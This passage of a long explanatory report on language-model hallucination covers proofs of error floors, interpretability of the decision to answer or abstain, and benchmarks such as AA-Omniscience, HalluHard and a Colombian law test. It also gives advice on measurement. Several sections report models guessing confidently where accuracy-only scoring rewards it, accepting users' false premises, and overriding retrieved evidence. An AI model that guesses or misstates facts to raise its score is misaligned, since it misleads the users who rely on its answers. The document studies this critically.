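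The floor also does not predict how often a model will actually be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, that most country capitals appear many times in training data, so the formula gives no floor for them, and models rarely get them wrong. But references to books and articles also tend to appear many times, on publishers' sites, personal pages and CVs, and models are notorious for inventing those.

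Kalai and colleagues suggest that the fault there is in how the model stores information, since a neural network records titles less reliably than a database. Their clearest case of a poor model is a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. It makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the two are equally common, it will choose the wrong one of "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

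### What the argument assumes

The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors, that there is one way to write each fact, and that users ask about facts in the same proportions as they appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when these assumptions fail. The proof also assumes that answers are random and unrelated. Error rates are probably lower when that assumption fails, because a model whose training data lacks someone's year of birth can often estimate it from a graduation date.

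A base model could avoid errors by saying "I don't know", and the formula allows for this. If the Eastholm model declined to answer about the 200 unfamiliar residents, it would make no errors. But if the training text always gives a date, the model would decline far more often than the text does, so $\delta$ would rise to 20% and cancel the floor.

Pretraining works against such a gap. Take the statements the model accepts, multiply their probabilities by a factor $s$, and rescale everything so that the total is still 1. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is the slope of the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ as $s$ moves away from 1:

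$$\delta = \left|\frac{d}{ds}\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}_s)\right|_{s=1}$$

If $\delta$ is not zero, a small change in $s$ would lower the loss, so training is not finished. This fits measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data doesn't eliminate false answers. The proofs for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) describe a model that memorizes every answer in its training data. On unfamiliar questions, it says "I don't know" at the same rate as that answer appears in the training distribution, and otherwise picks an answer at random. If that rate is one in ten, the model abstains on a tenth of the unfamiliar questions and guesses on the rest. It is perfectly calibrated, but its error rate is still about equal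 to the singleton rate.

So calibration in this sense does not make up for missing knowledge. A model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would also have a $\delta$ of zero, but it would have no information about which statements are true. $\delta$ only compares a model's output with its training text. Calibration in the everyday sense, where answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, is still worth having, and a model can achieve it despite a large $\delta$ by declining to respond whenever it lacks the answer.

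### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

To some extent, post-training teaches models to decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models but still hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues think progress is slower than it could be because of how developers score their models.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it will score about 68 and give about 32 false answers. If it says "I don't know" instead, it will score 60 and give none. Abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, because some answer always has a chance of being correct. A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this incentive. Web search leaves it in place, because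 guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked grade answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

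The 2026 paper also tests a simple safeguard on SimpleQA. The model answers twice, checks whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The shares of wrong answers below come from subtracting one published score from another, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

| Model | Correct, without → with safeguard | Wrong, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
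| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard would make GPT-5 a better source for most users, but the model would drop seven points on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. The experiment doesn't show that any developer has rejected a safeguard for this reason. Not every model loses points this way, since training Gemma 4 on hedging and refusals didn't lower its other scores.

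### What "inevitable" does and does not prove

Several papers claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable. Their main argument is diagonalization, a technique that goes back to Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list all models in one sequence and all questions in another. They then define the "true" answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 says, the true answer to question 2 as something other than what model 2 says, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, it might look like this:

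| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | no | no | **yes** |
| "Truth" | no | yes | no |

Every model in the list is wrong at least once, but only because the prover chose the truth to contradict it. The theorem proves that for any such list, there is some possible truth that every model gets wrong somewhere. It doesn't prove that they all get something wrong about the actual world, whose facts nobody chose to contradict them. The same argument applies to any computer program that answers questions, including the one in a pocket calculator.

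Mohsin and colleagues also state that each model fails on infinitely many questions. Their printed proof mistakenly picks the model to contradict on question $k$ with the formula $k \bmod (k+1)$, which always equals $k$, so it contradicts each model only once. The theorem is still true, and the proof works if it returns to each model infinitely often. But infinitely many failures can be a tiny share of all questions, and people may never ask any of those questions.

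Their argument from the halting problem is stronger, because the correct answers are fixed in advance. No program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. A model that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, a programmer could add a table of corrections and solve the problem, which Turing proved impossible. This matters to anyone who asks a model whether a loop will terminate, but the argument assumes that the model must answer yes or no. A model that may say "I don't know" can do so in hard cases and avoid a false answer.

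Cossio describes the definition used in an influential 2024 paper on the inevitability of hallucination, where each question has a single correct output and any other output is a hallucination. By that definition, a model that answers "I don't know" is hallucinating unless that is the correct output. Under the reference-world definition it isn't, because declining to answer makes no false claim.

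Mohsin and colleagues' third argument is that a finite model can't store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts. This is true, but a model doesn't have to invent the facts it lacks. Kalai and colleagues refute the claim that every system must hallucinate by describing one that never does. It has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and it says "I don't know" to everything else.

Hallucination rates vary widely between models. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test that asked 57 models to classify 200 invented species of microbe and let them answer "NA" for any they didn't know. GPT-5-nano made up a classification 0.5% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 92% of the time. A model that always answered "NA" would have scored perfectly, so the test measures restraint, not knowledge of microbes. Still, an operator's choice among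 these models affects this kind of error far more than any limit proved by computability theory.

### How models commit to an answer

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked inside language models for the point at which a model commits to answering. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, using three sets of questions that each mixed answerable and unanswerable ones. Some unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage or set of documents that lacked the necessary information.

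Before a model writes anything, it scores each possible first token. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". They used this margin to predict whether the model would answer (zero or more) or abstain (below zero), and the prediction was correct in 97.6% of cases.

The margin helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, it was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma.

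To find which parts of a model set the margin, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to every attention head (which moves information between positions in the text) and every feed-forward block (which processes each position separately). They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure to open or close them all. They labeled parts "commitment-promoting" if their gates stayed open under pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if their gates stayed closed under pressure to open. Together, the two groups made up a median of 5.2% of the parts. The commitment-promoting parts tended to act in earlier layers. The abstention-promoting parts tended to act in later ones, often too weakly to reverse the lean towards answering.

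Nguyen and colleagues then amplified each group. With the abstention group amplified up to threefold, the models answered about a third fewer of the unanswerable questions, but they also declined 42% of the answerable ones, up from 32%. Amplifying the commitment group lowered the share of answerable questions they declined from 32% to 21%, but raised the share of unanswerable questions they answered from 30% to 42%. The models still answered some unanswerable questions even when the abstention group was amplified a thousandfold.

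Removing parts of the model showed that the picture of an accelerator followed by a weak brake is too simple. Without the commitment group, 32% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering and only 3% flipped the other way, the opposite of what one would expect from its name. The labels reflect how much more a part contributes on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, and removing the group mostly damaged the model's ability to tell the two apart.

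A small classifier given the contributions of both groups made the right decision 81% of the time, 12 points better than the margin alone, and cut wrongly declined questions from 32% to 13%. So the models contained information about answerability that their decisions didn't fully use. That fits the idea that training favors guessing, but the study didn't compare models before and after post-training, so it can't show where the lean towards answering comes from. It also covers only questions that lack an answer, and doesn't address other errors, such as naming the wrong first mayor of Eastholm.

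### Colombian law without a search engine

The arguments about rare facts suggest that models should do worst on exact details that few texts repeat. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) offers a good test of this. Law students and the project's legal team wrote 1,084 questions, of which specialists kept 1,042 after review, covering ten areas of law. Of these, 305 are multiple choice with four options, 682 ask for a short answer and 55 ask for an analysis of a legal problem. Fifteen models answered at temperature 0, without web search or other tools.

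On multiple-choice questions, accuracy ranged from 0.577 for Command R to 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. On the 737 free-text questions, average correctness scores ranged from 0.309 for Nova Lite to 0.451 for GPT-5.4.

The score of 0.451 measures how closely the answers matched experts' reference answers, not the share that were right, and the two scales are not comparable. Two AI judges compared each answer's claims with those in an expert's reference answer. Matching claims determined three-quarters of the score and similarity of meaning the other quarter, so a true but incomplete answer lost points. A separate check suggests that automatic scoring can be harsh. An AI judge using a different method rated 8.8% of a sample of answers useful to a practicing lawyer, while human experts rated 41.8% of them useful. The judge and the experts ranked the models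 in a similar order, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

The hardest free-text legal questions mostly asked for arbitrary facts, as questions about birthdays do. Seven of the ten lowest-scoring questions asked for an exact article of a law or the name of a judge. The lowest score, 0.04, was for naming the judge who wrote a 2025 ruling. Questions about how two legal concepts differ averaged 0.51. Recency explains part of the gap, since some of the rulings appeared after the models' training data ended.

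Models also gave specific citations that were wrong. In a sample of 5,140 numbered citations, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% cited a real law that doesn't support the claim, and 1.6% cited a law that doesn't exist. A reviewer who checked only whether each law exists would have missed nearly all the errors.

Manrique and colleagues also had an AI judge score each answer's relevance, meaning how directly it addressed the question, whether or not it was true. Every model's average relevance was between 0.73 and 0.82. Across the 15 models, average relevance and average correctness had a correlation of −0.46, so models with more relevant answers tended to be less correct.

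That figure rests on only 15 points, and its p-value is 0.08, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 8% of the time. It also compares models rather than individual answers. Across all 11,055 answers the correlation was only 0.08, so a user has no reason to think a highly relevant answer is more likely to be false, and almost no reason to think it is more likely to be true. Relevance scores would therefore do little to help an operator filter out false legal answers.

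Manrique and colleagues conclude that fluency does not imply correctness. That is probably true, but relevance is a poor measure of fluency, because a clumsily written answer can still be on topic. No one measured how convincing readers found the answers, either.

Answer length may explain some of the negative correlation between relevance and correctness. Models that wrote longer answers tended to score higher on correctness, but a longer answer can include more material that the question didn't ask for. Qwen2.5 72B wrote the shortest answers, averaging 72 words, and scored 0.82 on relevance, the highest of any model, and 0.34 on correctness. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the longest, averaging 150 words, and scored 0.74 on relevance and 0.43 on correctness.

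## Measuring how often a model hallucinates

An airline that has written down its standard can measure how often its chatbot breaks that standard. This takes six steps: sample questions, split the answers into claims, find evidence about each claim, judge the claims, choose a denominator and report the uncertainty. A mistake in any step can change the result by more than the difference between two good models.

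### Choosing the questions

The questions should resemble what users ask, in similar proportions. Suppose nine in ten of the airline's customers ask about baggage, where the chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, and one in ten asks about refunds, where it is wrong 20%. Its overall error rate is then 3.8%, but a tester who writes 50 questions on each topic will get about 11%. The tester can spot the problem by breaking the results down by topic, and fix it by weighting each topic by its share of the chat logs.

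Public tests rarely resemble ordinary use, because their designers look for questions that models get wrong. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of factual recall for Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. An automated agent wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including law, health and software, and the researchers tried them on models from many labs to check that they were hard enough. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models score lower on the new version, although the models have not changed.

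Published questions can also leak into training data, and models should then do better on them than on questions the tester kept private. Artificial Analysis compared the two for 86 models in October 2026 and found that the models scored, on average, only 0.2 points higher on the private questions.

### Splitting answers into claims

AA-Omniscience mostly avoids splitting answers into claims by asking for a short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number. When a chatbot writes a paragraph, another language model usually splits it. The TechCorp summary's line about beating expectations counts as one false claim out of one if that model leaves it whole, and as one out of two if it separates the revenue from the comparison.

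The splitter can introduce errors of its own. If it shortens "you can apply within 90 days, provided you have not yet booked" to "you can apply within 90 days", it makes a true claim false. If it extracts "It ended in 2019" without the sentence that explains what "it" was, the claim is impossible to judge. It can also skip a claim, which hides any error in it. A reviewer can find skipped claims by crossing out everything the extracted claims cover in a few dozen answers and reading what remains.

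Measuring hallucination as the share of claims that are false favors wordy models. An answer with two false claims out of ten has a rate of 20%. If the model adds ten true background claims, the rate drops to 10%, but the user still reads the same two false ones. Reporting the number of false claims per answer alongside the rate shows that this number hasn't changed.

### Finding evidence and judging the claims

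Answer keys contain mistakes too. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 315 groups of related prompts and kept the 251 whose original prompt at least three out of four people solved. They then checked those groups for ambiguity, wrong reference answers, grading problems and variants that changed the task, and threw out 115, nearly half.

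When several strong models give the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may be wrong, so a person should review those cases first. But the models may still be at fault. In one of the surviving groups, about spatial reasoning, 15 of 18 models failed the same prompt even though the reviewers had found its answer key sound.

A language model usually grades the answers, and it needs rules for those that are almost right. One AA-Omniscience question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The grader should mark "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and an admission of not knowing as not attempted. Marking "25" as incorrect instead would raise the measured hallucination rate.

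Even a fairly good judge can badly distort a low rate. Let $r$ be the true share of false claims, $s$ the share of false claims that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

$$m = rs + (1-r)f$$

Suppose 5% of claims are false, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the true ones. The measured rate is 4.5% + 4.75%, or 9.25%, and more than half of the flagged claims are true. If people label a sample of claims by hand, the tester can estimate $s$ and $f$ and work backwards:

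$$r = \frac{m-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.0925-0.05}{0.90-0.05} = 0.05$$

The hand-labeled sample has to include claims that the judge passed. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as their judge and had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers it marked wrong. The review flagged about 3% of these as possibly correct or defensible, which is 0.3% of all answers. This suggests that the judge rarely failed answers unfairly, but the review left out the answers marked correct, so it could not find false answers that the judge had passed.

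Kelly and colleagues also had two models label the failed cases. The models agreed on the main cause 84% of the time, but one found hedging in 19% of cases and the other in 13%, so an operator with a special rule for hedged claims should test the judge on those claims. It also helps to record which judge produced each score. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives did, but version 1.1 of their test uses GPT-5.6 Luna.

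### Three denominators

Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and declines 30. Model B gets 85 right and 12 wrong, and declines 3.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, share of all questions | 60% | 85% | B |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 10% | 12% | A |
| Wrong answers, share of questions answered | 14.3% | 12.4% | B |
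| Wrong answers, share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 80% | A |

The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly indicates how many falsehoods users will receive, while the share of its answers that are wrong indicates how far to trust any one of them. The last row covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, where A usually declines and B usually guesses.

AA-Omniscience reports the last kind and calls it the hallucination rate. With $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct and $i$ incorrect answers, and $a$ questions declined,

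$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad \text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

B is wrong on 12 questions in 100, though its 80% hallucination rate is easy to misread as meaning that four out of five of its answers are false. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If B learned the answers to the three questions it declined, it would get 88 right and 12 wrong, and its hallucination rate would rise from 80% to 100%.

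On the index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, A scores 50 and B scores 73. A right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, which won't suit every use. If a wrong answer subtracted $k$ points instead, A would score $60 - 10k$ and B would score $85 - 12k$, so A would score higher only if $k$ were above 12.5. The operator of a literature tutor would probably choose B. For a system that gives out drug doses, a penalty of 12.5 points for a wrong answer may well be too low.

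Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. A would contribute 6 + 3.75 = 9.75 points to that index and B would contribute 8.5 + 1 = 9.5. B would therefore be slightly behind A on the Intelligence Index, although the same 200 answers put it well ahead on another of the firm's scores.

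### Current rates on AA-Omniscience

The table below shows late-2026 results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Entries marked "about", "under" or "at most" are calculated from the published figures.

| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Wrong, share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |
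| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | at most 66% | under 5% | 4% | at most 64 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | at most 66% | under 5% | 4% | at most 64 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and the highest net score. The difference between the two is the share of questions it gets wrong, about 12%. That is roughly 57% of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 57%, though rounding in the published figures means the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate. Neither Gemini model has one of the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so with a hallucination rate of 4%, their accuracy is at most about 66%.

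Which one is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If Carbon's accuracy were 60%, for example, it would be wrong on only 1.6% of all questions. It would then be better than Fable wherever a wrong answer did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer did good.

A low hallucination rate means little without the model's accuracy. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis at one point ranked an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, first with 1%. Models of that size can't store many facts, so they probably got these low rates by declining most questions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their index, where a model that declined every question would have scored 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

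In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. GPT-5 was wrong on about half of the questions. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index, at just 4.8. A later Artificial Analysis leaderboard for the same version of the benchmark put the highest accuracy at 57%, for GPT-5.5. The 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from the newer questions, so it isn't directly comparable.

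All these figures are for models with no search tool or documents. The questions are hard enough that only an expert should know the answers, and the models are told that declining is better than being wrong. A chatbot with a search engine and different instructions could hallucinate at a very different rate.

### How many questions are enough

If Models A and B faced another 100 questions, the counts would come out differently. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method because it works well for small counts, are 5.5% to 17.4% for A's 10 errors and 7.0% to 19.8% for B's 12. So 100 questions are too few to show which model makes more errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between error rates of 10% and 12%, a tester would need roughly 3,800 questions for each model, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same ones.

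The hallucination rate as AA-Omniscience defines it is even less certain, because its denominator leaves out correct answers. B's 80% comes from only 15 questions, with an interval of 55% to 93%. The more accurate a model is, the more questions it takes to measure this rate precisely.

Several models in Humanity's First Exam solved all 136 groups at least once, but even this perfect score has an interval, which Kelly and colleagues give as 97.3% to 100%.

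These calculations assume that the items are independent, but claims from the same answer seldom are. If a model names the wrong person as Eastholm's first mayor, the next five claims about the mayor's life are likely to be false too. A common solution is to redraw whole answers at random, with replacement, thousands of times and measure how much the rate varies. Kelly and colleagues do this with whole groups of prompts.

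### Asking the same question again

Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience once per model. Jackson and colleagues justified this by running some models ten times and finding that the standard deviation of the index was below 0.005, presumably on a scale where a perfect score is 1. The averages therefore change little from run to run.

Individual answers can vary a lot even when the overall score is stable. A model that gets the same 10 questions out of 100 wrong every time and one that has a 10% chance of error on every question will both score about 90% on each run. After five runs, though, the first will have answered 10% of the questions falsely at least once, and the second about 41%. Only repeated runs can distinguish the two, and the difference affects the choice of remedy, since a vote over several answers could reduce the second model's errors but not the first's.

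Humanity's First Exam measures this kind of consistency. Google DeepMind launched it on 24 November 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). It has 544 prompts in 136 groups, each with an original prompt and three variants, which might change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture. Images appear in 316 of the prompts. Kelly and colleagues gave each prompt six times to 18 models, without tools.

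Their main score is the probability that a model gets everything right when it tries each of the four prompts four times. If a model was right in $c$ of its six attempts at a prompt, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all right is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

Each prompt is attempted six times and scores 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. The group's score is the product of its four prompt scores, so a single wrong answer in 24 attempts cuts it from 100% to 33%.

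| Model | Right on a single attempt | Right on all 16 attempts in a group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on single attempts but by more than 29 points on the stricter score. On average, about half of the points the models lost on the stricter score came from prompts they failed all six times, and the other half from prompts they sometimes got right. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 63.1% to 80.5% but made little difference for Gemini 4 Neon, so operators should test a model with the settings they will use.

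These scores are not hallucination rates, because refusals and answers that ran out of space also count as failures. Still, 95% of the 5,823 failed attempts were wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5's score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if its non-answers counted as correct. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, such as by miscounting objects.

The scores are also a poor measure of error rates in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. People made mistakes too, getting 90.8% of the final original prompts right on a single try. Nobody tested how consistently people solve the variants.

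For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact studied consistency over a longer period by asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on contested topics. These 22 questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

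Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive topics. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied throughout. Full Fact also found a few clear failures of consistency, including a model that stopped answering coherently.

Daily testing can catch things that six attempts in one session would miss, such as a model update or a change in the law. The answer key then needs a date, because an answer that was right in the first week may be wrong in the tenth. Ten weeks of testing gives about 70 answers to each question but adds no new questions, so even a chatbot that answered all 22 correctly every day could have an error rate of up to about 13% on similar questions.

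### Why leaderboards disagree

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first for net score on AA-Omniscience and ninth on Humanity's First Exam. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Humanity's First Exam but isn't in the top three on AA-Omniscience for accuracy, net score or hallucination rate. Both leaderboards can be right because they test models on different tasks.

AA-Omniscience tests specialized facts that a model must have stored in its weights. Humanity's First Exam puts most of the necessary information in the prompt or the picture, so a model that has stored many facts can still fail, for example by miscounting keys on a ring. The tests also score refusals differently. Declining to answer doesn't reduce the AA-Omniscience net score and lowers the hallucination rate, but in Humanity's First Exam one refusal in 24 attempts counts against a model as much as one false answer.

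An operator should therefore draw up a shortlist from the leaderboard whose reference, tools and treatment of declined questions are closest to those of its own system. Neither test is very close for the airline, because its chatbot answers from fare rules in its context. The airline would have a better basis for its final choice if it took a few hundred questions from its own chat logs, asked each one several times and checked the answers against those rules.

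## Supplying context: documents, web search and conversation history

The airline's chatbot can reliably quote the right fare rule only if that rule is in its context. A small airline could paste every rule into every conversation. When there are thousands of documents, or the whole web, to draw on, software first has to find a few useful passages. This step is called retrieval. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, combines retrieval with a model that writes from the results.

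### From question to citation

Suppose a customer writes, "My father died and I flew home yesterday. Can I still get the discount?" The system then goes through six steps, each of which can add an error.

1. **Query.** The system turns the message into a search query. If it searches for "discount" and leaves out the death, it may find only student fares.
2. **Search.** Software compares the query with the stored passages. The bereavement policy may be missing from the collection.
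3. **Selection.** The system keeps the passages that rank highest. One may be irrelevant, or may be last year's policy.
4. **Insertion.** The system adds these passages to the model's context, where they may conflict with each other or with what the model learned in training.
5. **Answer.** The model may misread a passage or ignore it.
6. **Citation.** The model may cite a page that doesn't exist or misidentify it, which is a reference failure. It may also cite a real page that doesn't support the claim, which is a content failure.

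The search step often works by comparing meanings. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, describes a small system in which one model converts the question $q$ and each passage $d$ into lists of 384 numbers, $\mathbf{e}_q$ and $\mathbf{e}_d$. The software then picks the three passages with the highest similarity to the question:

$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{\mathbf{e}_q \cdot \mathbf{e}_d}{\lVert\mathbf{e}_q\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_d\rVert}$$

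Texts on the same topic get similar lists, so a passage can score highly without answering the question. For example, last year's bereavement policy would probably score about as well as this year's.

### Where chatbots with web search go wrong

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on same-day news. Over 14 days in February 2026, they made 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC stories in six languages and gave them to the chatbots with web search on. The chatbots were right 88.1% of the time, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 95.6% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate the chatbots' accuracy, which fell by 16 to 17 points in a one-day check without answer options.

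Search made a large difference. On the questions about the US and Canada, turning it off cost the chatbots between 31 and 46 percentage points and left them at 51% to 61%, where random guessing would get 20%. Three AI judges then sorted the 1,497 errors that the chatbots made with search on:

| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
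| The chatbot used a source on the same topic with different details | 32.7% |
| It had the right information but gave an answer that software couldn't score | 9.2% |
| It overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
| It attached a fact to the wrong person, organization or place | 4.5% |
| It misread the right source | 3.3% |
| It confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
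| It dropped or misapplied a qualifier such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

More than 70% of the errors therefore arose before the chatbot had the right source in its context. These errors can't all be attributed to the search engine, because the model often writes the query and chooses among the results. The shares are approximate, since all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors.

In one case, a BBC article in Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots gave the 10–12% figure from English-language sources. Suzgun and colleagues don't consider this a hallucination in the usual sense, because the answer matched the sources the chatbots used. Under the reference-world definition, it is a hallucination if the Hindi article is the reference. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with at least 88.9% in each of the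 other languages.

The presence of a citation was little help in judging whether an answer was correct. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its responses and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time.

Users can also introduce errors. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in real news questions, for example by attributing to the Heritage Foundation a figure that came from the Center for Progressive Reform. The four chatbots they tested scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions but 19% to 70% on the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. These questions were designed to mislead, so accuracy probably drops less in everyday use, but customers do misremember rules. An airline could test its chatbot by asking how to use "your 90-day refund rule" when no such rule exists.

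Flagging a false premise did not guarantee a right answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false premises and scored 46%, while Grok 4 flagged 59% and scored 70%, because its search often turned up the correct facts anyway.

### HalluHard: checking the sources behind the claims

Finding content failures requires reading the cited sources. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard, published in February 2026, to automate this. It has 950 seed questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One legal question is whether a court can admit a witness's testimony about a mechanic's travel plans. Another language model writes a follow-up question after each of the model's first two answers, so every conversation has three turns. The prompts include an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

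For law, research and medicine, an AI judge extracts claims along with their citations. It searches the web up to five times per claim, opens the most promising pages and PDFs, and selects about 1,500 words of relevant text. It marks the claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support the claim. For coding, the judge reads the whole response and marks it as a hallucination if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

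Two postgraduate students also labeled more than 120 claims from ten responses to the research questions. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of decisions about whether the source existed and 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5% of these decisions, respectively. An older automatic checker, which reads only search snippets, matched the consensus on 81.8% of decisions about support. Reading full texts therefore seems to help, but the sample was only ten responses from one field.

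To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 seed questions in each of the three citation-based fields and judged up to five claims per answer. They used all 200 coding questions. The table shows hallucination rates for the two models they tested both with and without web search:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with search | GPT-5.2-thinking, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
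| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate. That average combines the share of false claims in three fields with the share of flawed responses in coding, so it is more useful for comparing settings than for predicting how often users will see errors. Both models date from late 2025, and current ones may well do better.

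The rise in Claude's coding errors is weak evidence that search harms code. The rise was 3.3 percentage points, with 600 responses per setting, which could easily be chance, and about two-thirds of it came from one language, Elixir. GPT-5.2-thinking's coding error rate fell by half with search. The small rise in its error rate on legal cases could also be chance.

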